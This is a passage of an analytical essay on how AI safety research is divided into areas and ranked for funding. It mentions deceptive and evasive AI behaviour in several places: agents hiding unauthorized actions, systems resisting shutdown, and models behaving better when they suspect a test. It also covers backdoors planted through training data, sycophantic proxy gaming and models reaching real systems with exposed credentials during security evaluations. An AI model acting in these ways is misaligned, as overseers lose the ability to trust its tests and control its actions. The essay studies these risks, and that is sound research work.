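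Investigations can help prevent extinction only if smaller incidents give warning first. Some probably will, as when AI agents try to hide unauthorized actions, but a new kind of system might cause a disaster without any useful warning. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended preparing tools and ideas for times of crisis, so their remarks about irreversible harm shouldn't be read as a case against all work on response.

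#### Is this alignment research?

A sceptic could accept these replies and still object that most of the work is policy and operations rather than alignment research. This is correct under a narrow definition of alignment, but that definition also excludes robustness and monitoring. If the question covers technical safety research in general, the objection applies to only some of the work.

Legislators decide who pays compensation and who has to report an incident, and emergency agencies run exercises. Technical researchers have little to add to much of this, so it is rightly a small part of their work. But many of the remedies proposed in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) are technical. It describes current incident response as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and its proposals include tools to detect tampering with a model, trace compromised training data and automatically restore a version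 known to be safe. Checking for dormant copies of a hostile system would be another difficult technical problem.

Tools for responding after harm look neglected. A funder doesn't need a particular view of existential risk to support them, because the same methods could help a company investigate a leak of customer records and help a government deal with a system that resists shutdown.

Help for people whom AI has already hurt is in the bottom left cell of the matrix, where the neglected column meets the neglected row. Doctors and counsellors know how to treat many of the resulting problems, but they may not know how to help someone leave a chatbot they love or recover from a delusion that a chatbot encouraged for months. Clinical researchers are much better placed than AI safety researchers to find out, but they would need funding and AI companies' help in reaching the people affected.

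## Research that crosses the boundaries between areas

Research on helping people whom AI has already hurt doesn't clearly fit any of the four areas. Other research could fit into two or three of them. Without a formal test of how consistently people sort research into the areas, the best available evidence is how the division's designers sorted difficult topics.

### Honesty, proxy gaming and dangerous abilities

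An honest AI system asserts only what it believes, while a truthful one asserts only what is correct. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that reports whether something is a bird or a plane. If the system mistakes a plane for a bird and reports a bird, it is honest but not truthful.

Hendrycks and colleagues listed honesty under monitoring in their 2021 paper, but Hendrycks and Mazeika listed it under alignment in 2022, as does the ML Safety website. The 2021 paper already had work on honesty in both areas, so the move wasn't simply a correction. Its monitoring section proposes tests that catch a model contradicting itself, since such a model can't be asserting only what it believes. Its alignment section suggests that research on controlling the text a model writes could help chatbots show virtues such as honesty.

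Hendrycks and Mazeika also put two kinds of work under the heading "Honest AI". Some researchers try to detect dishonesty by finding out what a model holds to be true, perhaps by examining its internal representations, which is monitoring. Others try to build models that output only what they hold to be true, which is alignment. Two informed people would probably agree on which area each kind of work belongs to, even if they disagreed about where "honesty" belongs. Honesty is harder to place because it is a property people want in a model, and both kinds of work serve it.

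A project that uses a lie detector to train a model belongs in both areas, but neither label indicates that the developer can no longer treat the detector as an independent check. The training may have taught the model to pass the detector without making it honest.

Proxy gaming is also difficult because the problem is in one area and most of the remedies are in others. Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. The fault lay in the objective, so the problem counts as alignment. But the governor could have demanded better proof that each cobra was wild, or sent inspectors to look for cobra farms. In AI, the first remedy would count as robustness and the second as monitoring.

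The 2021 paper recommends that developers make the model that scores an AI agent's behaviour harder to fool and test it regularly for loopholes. It also recommends using anomaly detectors to notice deceptive or unexpected behaviour and to decide when to stop the agent. Finally, it suggests building systems to check claims that people couldn't verify in a reasonable time. A paper on scoring models that resist manipulation could therefore go under alignment, based on the problem it addresses, or under robustness, based on its method.

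Removing dangerous abilities from a model fits the definition of alignment, but the 2021 paper puts it under monitoring. It is hard to separate from searching for those abilities, because a team that removes one has to search again to check that it is gone. The paper also proposes that researchers deliberately hide known flaws in a model to test whether their search methods can find them. Funding one team to search and another to remove, because the work falls in two areas, would probably make both jobs harder.

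Backdoors, which are hidden flaws planted by an attacker, add a third possible area. Suppose an attacker gets past a facial recognition system at a door. If the attacker altered their appearance to exploit an ordinary weakness in the system, research to prevent the attack counts as robustness. If the attacker tampered with the training data months earlier so that the system admits anyone wearing a certain necklace, research to prevent it counts as monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the research by when the attacker interferes, which makes sense to researchers because the technical methods differ, but the harm to the people inside the building is the same in both cases.

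### Would three areas work better than four?

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Mazeika divided "a large share of safety research" into AI security, transparency and machine ethics, but did not claim that these areas cover everything. The table shows one reasonable way to place the same difficult cases in each division.

| Work | Four-area division | Three-part division |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a conflict between a model's answers and its internal state | Monitoring | Transparency |
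| Training a model not to lie | Alignment | Machine ethics |
| Making a scoring model harder to fool | Robustness or alignment | AI security |
| Finding a planted backdoor | Monitoring | AI security or transparency |
| Making a model forget a dangerous ability | Alignment by definition, monitoring in the 2021 paper | No clear place |
| Recognizing a stop sign in an unusual position | Robustness | No clear place |

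The three-part division handles scoring models better, since anyone who tries to fool one is an adversary, whatever the purpose. It also matches how people train and work, so a security specialist, an interpretability researcher and a moral philosopher would each know which part covers their field. But it has no obvious place for accidents that involve no adversary, which make up half of robustness in the 2021 list. Backdoors remain on a boundary between areas in both divisions.

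Redrawing the areas therefore moves the difficult cases without eliminating them. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have expected this, because they called their problems "interconnected and interdependent". Their example was anomaly detection, which can reveal proxy gaming, flag suspicious activity on a computer network, and trigger a fail-safe when something unexpected happens.

### When overlap matters

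Some overlap is harmless. Software that detects intruders and malware appears in three of the four areas in the 2021 paper. It comes under robustness because attackers try to fool it, under monitoring because it should detect unfamiliar attacks, and under systemic safety because it protects the computers on which AI systems run. Listing the topic in several places makes it easier for students to find, and a directory can do this by giving such work several labels.

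Counting papers is different, because a paper that is counted only once must be assigned to a single area. In the conference count, for example, 164 of the 2,328 safety papers were on scalable oversight, or helping people judge difficult AI outputs. This work is monitoring if people use it to catch a system's mistakes and alignment if they use it to give better feedback for training, and many projects do both.

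Without the smaller topics, monitoring would have 710 papers (657 on interpretability and 53 on monitoring itself), and alignment would have the 457 on alignment training. Counting scalable oversight under alignment raises alignment's total to 621, only 89 fewer than monitoring. Counting it under monitoring instead widens the gap to 417. A funder could conclude from the same papers either that the two areas are roughly balanced or that alignment is badly behind. The sensible precaution is to recount the papers with the doubtful topics moved, and to ignore any gap that disappears.

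Overlap can also mislead people about how well protected they are. If a company uses the same method for detecting dishonesty to train its model and to monitor it, its safety plan may list one measure under alignment and another under monitoring. The company may think these are independent protections, even though a flaw in the method would weaken both.

### Layers that fail together

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Swiss cheese model to illustrate the case for working on all four areas, treating each area as a slice. They called the picture "highly simplified". The slices give more protection if their holes are in different places.

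Suppose a company has three layers of protection, and each fails to stop 10% of an AI system's dangerous actions. If the failures are independent, so that getting past one layer doesn't make an action any more likely to get past the next, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three layers in 5% of cases. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases it misses about 5.3%. The joint miss rate is then:

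0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

If the company tested each layer alone, it would catch exactly the same share of dangerous actions, yet about 50 times as many get past all three. To detect the difference, the company has to test the layers together on the same cases and check whether they miss the same ones.

The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth paying for. The table shows how many of 10,000 dangerous actions get through every layer:

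| Protection | Independent failures | One cause defeats every layer in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 10 | 501 |
| A fourth layer of the same kind | 1 | 500 |
| Each layer's other failures halved | About 1 | 500 |
| The shared cause halved | Not applicable | 251 |

Another layer stops nine out of ten of the actions that still get through if the layers fail independently, but when they fail from a shared cause, adding a layer exposed to that cause or greatly improving the existing ones stops almost none. The best project would then make the shared cause rarer or add a layer that it doesn't affect. A funder who spread money evenly over four areas could miss that project, because the areas group research by how it reduces risk and a shared cause can affect all of them.

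The 2021 paper gives a reason to doubt that the four areas fail independently. If people rely on robust scoring models and good monitoring to prevent proxy gaming, a weakness in either one also weakens alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika list redundancy as a principle of safe design, meaning the use of similar components so that no single failure is fatal. Redundancy protects well against random faults, such as a burnt-out sensor, but less well against a design flaw, which similar components are likely to share.

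#### Models that suspect a test

Developers use tests to check almost every other protection, so a flaw in the tests could cause several protections to fail together. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Volkswagen, which built cars to get past emissions monitors, and warned that advanced AI systems might also start to behave differently when people are watching.

Suppose a developer relies on safety training, a monitor and a release decision for protection. If the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, all three become weaker. The developer will overestimate how well the training worked, the examples used to set the monitor's alarms will be unrepresentative, and the people deciding on the release will see results that make the model look safer than it is.

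Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

This belief alone isn't deception, because the model was in a test and could notice that without acting any differently. To judge how much such suspicion undermines a test, researchers also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, and whether its behaviour changes when it does. A model that always suspects a test, and behaves well as a result, would be easier to predict than one that can tell tests from ordinary work.

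Some of the other design principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika list depend less on a model's behaviour in tests. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions it needs for its task. Separation of duties means that no agent can misuse a system on its own, and loose coupling keeps a failure in one part from spreading quickly to the rest. These principles limit the damage a model can do, whatever its tests showed. They can still fail for the same reason as the other layers if a company grants a model wide permissions because it tested well.

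### When general progress looks like safety progress

The boundary between safety research and the rest of AI research is also a problem, because better training methods and larger models improve many abilities at once, including some that people count as safety. A safety area can therefore appear to be making good progress when its researchers have contributed very little.

Hendrycks and Mazeika raised this problem in 2022. They gave the example of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. They recommended that researchers report how a safety method affects general abilities as well as safety. More accurate image classifiers, for example, were generally better at spotting anomalies, but some methods improved anomaly detection without much change in accuracy. Reporting both effects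 would help identify methods like these, whose safety gains would not have come from ordinary progress.

Two years later, Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tested the idea on a larger scale. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, of abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. They put the scores on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of general capability. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85 on it, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small one, scored −7.56.

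Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean that the models ranked in the same order for safety as for capability, and −100% would mean that the order was reversed. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, is about 82%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

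| Topic | Benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench: quality of answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena: which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS: recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI: avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy: not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
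| Bias | Discrim-Eval: treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs: avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY: questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| | GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% |

(For calibration, the comparison is with accuracy on one test of general knowledge.)

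More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A company that reported only the ETHICS score could have shown steady progress while sycophancy got worse. The following year, the GPT-4o update showed how much trouble sycophancy can cause in a capable model.

The two calibration measures differ sharply, even though both describe how well a model judges its own certainty. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but almost useless. A forecaster who knows which days will be wet gets a much better Brier score, because that score also measures accuracy. Researchers can fairly use the Brier score to compare two calibration methods on one model, but when they compare different models, it mostly shows which one is more accurate.

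#### What the correlations can't settle

A high correlation suggests only that research on a safety problem may have added little to what would have happened anyway. The problem can still be important, since users benefit if more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero.

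The method also can't separate capability from other factors correlated with it. Companies that can afford to train the largest models can usually afford more safety work too. If they do more of it on their best models, safety and capability will rise together even though the safety work itself improved safety. Researchers could check this by comparing versions of a single model with and without the safety training.

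The result for scalable oversight is the most open to dispute. GPQA and QuALITY supply questions for experiments in which people try to get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. A more capable model will answer more of the questions correctly by itself. The relevant measure for oversight is how much a method improves people's judgment of the answers, and a model's own score doesn't measure that. Ren and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to papers that present a higher score on such questions as progress in safety.

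The models in the study are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages are out of date. The method still works, and anyone can repeat it with newer models and benchmarks.

The most useful finding for the four-area division is that results vary widely within each topic. Calibration belongs to monitoring, and its two measures have correlations of 95.5% and 20.1%. Work on ethics mostly belongs to alignment, and its three benchmarks range from 82% to −67%. Knowing a benchmark's area would not have been enough to predict whether general progress would improve it. Ren and colleagues similarly found that verbal arguments for and against each topic were a poor guide to the correlations.

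### Hazards as states of a whole system

A more basic objection from system safety engineers is that sorting research by hazard assumes people can locate a hazard, for example in the model or in its surroundings. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe draws on Nancy Leveson's work to argue that this assumption is often mistaken.

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger. Leveson defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A car crash illustrates the difference. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a lorry crossed the road in front of it. The car didn't brake, and the driver died. US investigators found that the car's automation could not identify the crossing lorry, and that its design let drivers rely on it too much and stop paying attention for long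 periods.

Neither weakness had to be fatal by itself. An attentive driver could have braked for a lorry the car missed, and a car with better vision could have protected an inattentive driver. By Leveson's definition, the hazard was a car moving under automatic control when neither the automation nor the driver would notice an obstacle. That hazard arose from the software and the driver together, so an inspector who examined each separately could have overlooked it.

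Some hazards also develop over time. Dobbe describes police forces that use a model to predict where crimes will happen. Engineers can adjust the model to meet a mathematical standard of fairness. But if officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests enter the data, and a later model trained on them will learn the same pattern. The way people use the model then reintroduces the bias, even if the engineers did their part well.

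Most of the remedies for the Tesla accident fit into one of the four areas. Better vision falls under robustness, and a device that checks whether the driver is watching the road is close to monitoring. The objection is that people who start with the areas may never identify the combination that makes the remedies necessary.

#### A sepsis alarm, step by step

Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such combinations before an accident. *From Silos to Systems*, which Dobbe co-wrote, applies it to three AI systems. One is a program that a Dutch hospital is developing to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in very premature babies. Sepsis is hard to diagnose because its signs resemble those of other conditions and laboratory tests detect it late, but giving antibiotics too readily also harms babies. The hospital was running the program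 in the background for research, and doctors were not yet acting on its predictions.

The analysis starts with what people could lose, which for this program includes a baby's life or health, doctors' time and reputation, and patients' privacy. The analysts also draw boundaries around the parts of the system that someone can control, which here are collecting the data, building the model and using it on the ward. They then list hazards within each boundary. On the ward, a doctor might misunderstand the program's output, prescribe antibiotics to a baby without sepsis, or diagnose the disease too late.

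A much less obvious hazard in the data is that the records might include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could look accurate while flagging cases doctors already suspected, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. For the sepsis program, they needed two versions of the ward diagram because the program's role depends on the hospital's rules. When doctors may ignore an alarm, they control the treatment and the program only informs them, but the program partly controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on alarms. An error is therefore more dangerous under the stricter rule, even if the model and its accuracy are the same.

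Next, the analysts take each action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities:

- someone or something fails to take the action when it is needed;
- the action happens when it shouldn't, or in an incorrect form;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

For the alarm, the analysts identified cases in which the program fails to warn about a high-risk baby, raises a false alarm, warns too late or warns too often. They asked the same questions about a doctor ordering a blood test, and about diagnosis and treatment. In total, they found 12 unsafe actions on the ward.

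The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. Frequent false alarms might lead staff to ignore the program and miss a real one. A silent program can also do harm, because a doctor who expects a warning may assume the baby is safe when none comes, and wait. Engineers can then turn these scenarios into requirements, such as a limit on false alarms or training that explains what silence means.

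Testing only the model's accuracy could have given acceptable results and missed both scenarios. The diagram also helps people trace a harm to its causes afterwards. A wrong diagnosis might come from gaps in the data, a badly trained model, a doctor who misread the alarm, or a combination of these.

STPA treats every relationship as control and feedback, which doesn't suit doctors who reach a decision together. Its results also depend on what the analysts value and where they draw the boundaries, and *From Silos to Systems* recommends having several people do the analysis and compare their lists. In the three case studies, one researcher led each analysis and others reviewed it, so we don't know how closely independent analysts would agree. None of the cases involved an AI agent that plans and acts on its own. Because the sepsis program wasn't yet affecting treatment, the study can't show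 that the analysis prevented any harm.

#### How much of the objection remains

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already accepted much of this. Their paper includes a diagram of control and feedback adapted from Leveson and describes safety as an "emergent property" of people, organizations and technology together, so it would be unfair to say they think a safe model is enough.

The remaining disagreement is about where this insight belongs. The four-area division puts most of it under monitoring and systemic safety, which lets researchers in robustness and alignment treat safety as a property of the model. On Leveson's view, they need it too. Whether an alarm threshold is safe depends on how many babies each nurse looks after, and whether a car's vision is good enough depends on how closely the driver is watching. A researcher who improves either one without considering how it will be used may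 be solving the wrong problem.

The division can also be defended on practical grounds. STPA needs a particular system, with known users and someone who can explain how it works. Researchers who develop an anomaly detector may not know whether a hospital, a bank or a power company will use it, and they can't draw a control diagram for all three. Some of the systems that worry Hendrycks and Mazeika most don't exist yet. A general label such as "monitoring" may be the most specific one that anyone can honestly give such work.

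The two approaches can also work in sequence. Organizations that run AI systems could use STPA to find unsafe actions that they have no good way to prevent, and pass these to researchers as problems. If ten hospitals independently found that staff ignored their alarms, that would be a strong reason to study false alarms. Researchers would also learn from these findings how many false alarms a busy ward can tolerate, which they couldn't learn by testing the model alone.

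## Turning categories into a ranking of research

If ten hospitals find that staff ignore their alarms, researchers have a well-documented problem, but they still have to decide whether to work on it or on deceptive models, planted backdoors or something else in the field. Classifying it as monitoring doesn't settle that choice. Someone choosing between projects needs to know how much harm each could prevent, how likely it is to succeed, who else is working on it and what people would have to give up for it. A category includes none of this information, which is why Haddon warned that his matrix is no formula for action.

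O'Brien and colleagues turned categories into a ranking by asking experts, while Hendrycks and colleagues scored their 12 problems themselves. The field of injury prevention has a method that starts from a community's values.

### How the 2021 paper scored its problems

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each problem one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The levels mean roughly the following:

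| Points | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress reduces the risk of catastrophes | One of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | Even a large effort probably wouldn't achieve much yet |
| 2 | Progress directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes | Some attention at leading conferences, or plenty for closely related problems | Researchers can expect steady progress |
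| 3 | Progress directly reduces the risk of more plausible permanent catastrophes | Few papers at leading conferences | A large effort would achieve a lot, and some gains are obviously easy |

They didn't combine the scores. The last column below multiplies them, as a rough measure of how much good one more researcher would do.

| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
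|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black Swans and tail risks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Monitoring | Representative outputs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Monitoring | Hidden functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Alignment | Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Alignment | Translating values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
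| Alignment | Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Systemic safety | Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision-making | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Anomaly detection and cybersecurity share first place, and adversarial robustness is last. The category averages are 14 for monitoring, 13 for systemic safety, 9.6 for alignment and 6 for robustness.

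These numbers allow a rough test of whether knowing a problem's area helps to rank it. The area accounts for about 43% of the variance in the products, but sorting the 12 problems at random into groups of the same sizes would account for about 27% on average. Monitoring and robustness differ most clearly, since the lowest product in monitoring (12) is higher than the highest in robustness (8). In systemic safety, though, one problem ties for first place and the other scores less than half as much, a difference a funder couldn't see from the area names alone.

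### Why the products are only a rough check

Multiplying the three factors makes sense if people measure them in units that fit together:

Benefit of one more researcher = value of solving the whole problem × share solved for each 1% increase in researchers × percentage increase that one researcher represents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good and that each 1% increase in researchers solves another 0.1% of it. If 20 people work on the problem, adding one is a 5% increase, which solves another 0.5% of it and does 5 units of good. If 200 people work on it, adding one is a 0.5% increase, which does 0.5 units of good.

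A tenfold difference in crowding therefore makes a tenfold difference in benefit, but the neglectedness scores can differ by at most a factor of three. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their scores measure marginal impact, meaning what one more person adds, and that neglected problems would "suddenly become overcrowded" if everyone acted on the scores. In the example, if 180 people joined the 20, the next person would do a tenth as much good.

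The points are also ordinal, so they rank the levels but don't fix the distance between them. Someone who thinks that preventing a more plausible permanent catastrophe matters far more than the level below might score the importance levels as 1, 3 and 9. Anomaly detection would then score 54 and cybersecurity 27, which would move cybersecurity from joint first to sixth. Alignment's average (21.6) would also overtake systemic safety's (19.5).

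Some comparisons don't depend on the spacing between levels. Anomaly detection scores at least as high as eight of the other 11 problems on every factor, and higher on at least one, so it ranks above those eight whatever values the levels are given. The exceptions are the three problems with top marks for neglectedness. A funder can rely on comparisons like these much more than on the products, although these comparisons leave many pairs of problems unranked.

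Hendrycks and colleagues called the scores a rough sketch and gave other reasons to treat them with caution. A well-studied problem can have neglected parts. In adversarial robustness, one such part is defending against attacks whose form nobody knows in advance. Newcomers may do better on a popular problem with clear next steps than on a neglected one where nobody knows how to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues also thought safety research would need a large and capable research community, whichever problems turned out to matter most.

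### New scores nine months later

In June 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks, in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, scored a revised list of 12 problems on the same three factors. Multiplying those scores gives a different order for the areas:

| Area | Average product, 2021 paper | Average product, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 14 | 7.75 |
| Alignment | 9.6 | 15.75 |
| Systemic safety | 13 | 13 |

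Monitoring fell from first to third, and alignment rose from third to first. This was partly because honesty, which scored 18, moved from monitoring to alignment, while transparency, which scored 3, was added to monitoring. Putting honesty back under monitoring and leaving out transparency would raise monitoring's average to 11.5. The rest of monitoring's fall comes from lower scores. Woodside and Hendrycks lowered the tractability score for anomaly detection from three to two and said that progress on it was even slower than in adversarial robustness, perhaps because fewer people worked on it.

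The scores didn't have to match, because the 2021 paper was written for academics and the 2022 post dealt openly with existential risk. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues posted the final version of their paper six days after the post without changing its scores. A funder who looked up Hendrycks's priorities that month could have found monitoring at the top or near the bottom, depending on which list they read.

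Other researchers have used the same words to measure different things. In November 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave ten research areas "entirely subjective" scores for how much they would help prevent risks comparable to human extinction. He gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 6 for neglect. Woodside and Hendrycks also considered transparency very important, but gave it the lowest possible score for neglectedness because it had many researchers and plenty of money.

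The disagreement is largely about the meaning of "neglect". Critch compared the technical progress an area had made with the progress it needed, whereas Woodside and Hendrycks looked at how many people were working on it. If a hundred teams try to solve a problem and all fail, it is badly neglected in Critch's sense but crowded in Woodside and Hendrycks's. Another team deciding whether to work on the problem probably needs Woodside and Hendrycks's measure, along with an explanation of why the others failed.

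Critch also considered whether research might do harm. He gave work on robustness to changing conditions only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, partly because companies would mostly use it to release more AI products sooner. For each of their areas, Woodside and Hendrycks discussed the similar danger that safety research may make AI systems more capable in general. They didn't score this danger, however, and a product of three positive numbers is positive even when a project would do more harm than good.

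### The scores in hindsight

#### Cybersecurity

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of AI-powered cyberattacks "speculative" but described the danger quite accurately. They expected AI to reduce the skill hacking requires and to make attacks faster and more numerous. They also expected AI tools to eventually repair software flaws as well as find them.

Both expectations have come true. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The top score for tractability therefore looks right.

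In early November experts had not yet observed a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

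Hendrycks and colleagues were less accurate about how defence would work. They thought offensive and defensive research might diverge, and they recommended techniques that were "clearly defensive". But the hacking software in the recent attacks began as a red-teaming tool for defenders. The attackers also exploited only familiar weaknesses, so many organizations needed basic security measures more than new research.

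Their discussion of cybersecurity also focused on people who attack AI systems or use AI to attack others. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Preventing this requires better control of the models and the test environment, as well as better protection against outsiders.

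The neglectedness score would need revision too. Big technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, so the work is no longer rare. But much of it never becomes a conference paper, so someone using the 2021 definition of neglectedness could still conclude that hardly anyone does it.

#### Transparency

Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the 2021 paper focused on narrower problems, such as honesty and emergent abilities, rather than calling broadly for interpretability, because they were more tractable and neglected. When transparency got its own entry in 2022, it received one point each for neglectedness and tractability. Woodside and Hendrycks criticized the field for never finding a solid approach and for missing its own goals, such as finding a function deliberately hidden in a model.

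The neglectedness score has held up well, since interpretability became the largest safety topic at the main machine learning conferences. The tractability score now looks right for explaining networks fully, which Anthropic's team did find difficult, but too low for translating a model's internal activity into text, where the team made progress. The 2022 post's criticisms of transparency research included a suggestion to look for deception directly instead of trying to understand the whole model, which is close to the change of direction that the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic later made. Separate scores for the two goals would have been much more useful to a funder than one score for transparency.

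#### Compelling chatbots and proxy gaming

In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues asked how people should act if many of them spend most of their time with "compelling bots" and little with other humans. This was an impressive guess more than a year before ChatGPT, but they used it as an example for value clarification, which scored only 6, and proposed AI systems that could do philosophy. Researchers who later studied loneliness among chatbot users needed trials and surveys of those users, and the list of 12 problems had no entry for such work.

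Proxy gaming scored 12 in 2021 but got no score in 2022, because Woodside and Hendrycks had dropped it from the list. It looked to them like a combination of other areas, though they thought it might eventually become a distinct one. Less than three years later, OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update, a likely case of proxy gaming. Their reason for merging the topic was sensible, but readers of the ranking could no longer tell how important Woodside and Hendrycks thought the problem was.

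### Runyan's third dimension

Carol Runyan, who set out the timing rule, noticed that people could fill a Haddon matrix with good ideas and still have no way to choose among them. In 1998 she added a third dimension, a set of values for judging each idea. She suggested seven to begin with:

- **Effectiveness:** how well a measure works in practice, which may differ from its results in a controlled trial.
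- **Cost:** how much it costs, who pays, and what it would cost to do nothing.
- **Freedom:** whose freedom it restricts. One person's freedom to carry a concealed gun, for example, reduces another's freedom to avoid armed people.
- **Equity:** whether it treats everyone alike, as childproof packaging does, or gives extra help to people at greater risk, as when a town gives smoke detectors to poor households.
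- **Stigmatization:** whether it shames anyone, such as children who have to identify themselves as poor to get a free bicycle helmet.
- **Community preferences:** whether the people affected want it, since they may not cooperate if they don't.
- **Feasibility:** whether the technology exists, the politics allow it, and the organization has the money and staff.

Planners choose the values and weight them before they collect ideas, which makes it harder to adjust the weights to suit a favourite project. They consider feasibility last, because people who start with it tend to reject promising ideas too soon, and because public demand can make a measure feasible later. Planners can then score each option on each value, multiply the scores by the weights and add the results. Where they have no data, they make an educated guess and record it so that others can revise it.

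Other groups have adapted the list. *Preventing overdoses involving stimulants*, a study protocol, adds values including cost, feasibility, acceptability, equity and timeline to a Haddon matrix. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework*, which helps health authorities choose between options, also includes the certainty of the evidence. Weak evidence usually counts against an option when a health authority is choosing, but it can be the best reason for a research funder to pay for a study.

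Runyan's list has no counterpart to neglectedness. A town needs its own smoke detectors even if other towns already have them, but a published research result is available to everyone, so paying a second team to find it usually adds less. Anyone using her method to choose AI research should add neglectedness to the list.

### Two AI proposals and two sets of weights

Anomaly detection and cybersecurity tied at 18 in the 2021 scores, which don't reflect the very different objections to each. Woodside and Hendrycks listed the criticisms that anomaly detection could make totalitarian surveillance more feasible and that funders of cybersecurity research would have to strongly discourage work that helps attackers.

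Suppose one team proposes a monitor that reads every conversation with a chatbot and flags new kinds of misuse for staff to review. Another team proposes a tool that finds and repairs flaws in free software used by small hospitals. The table gives each proposal an invented score from 1 (bad) to 5 (good) on six of Runyan's values, leaving feasibility for later. Two funders have each divided ten points among the values to weight them.

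| Value | Misuse monitor | Repair tool | First funder's weight | Second funder's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cost | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Freedom | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Equity | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Avoiding stigma | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Community preferences | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The first funder cares mostly about effectiveness and cost. The monitor gets (5 × 4) + (3 × 4) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 36, and the repair tool gets 30. With the second funder's weights, the monitor gets 28 and the repair tool gets 38. The funders agree on every fact about the proposals but prefer different ones because they value different things.

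The first funder's choice is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Moving one point from cost to freedom produces a tie at 33, and moving a second puts the repair tool ahead, 36 to 30. So a funder who isn't sure how much privacy matters should not treat the monitor's lead as firm.

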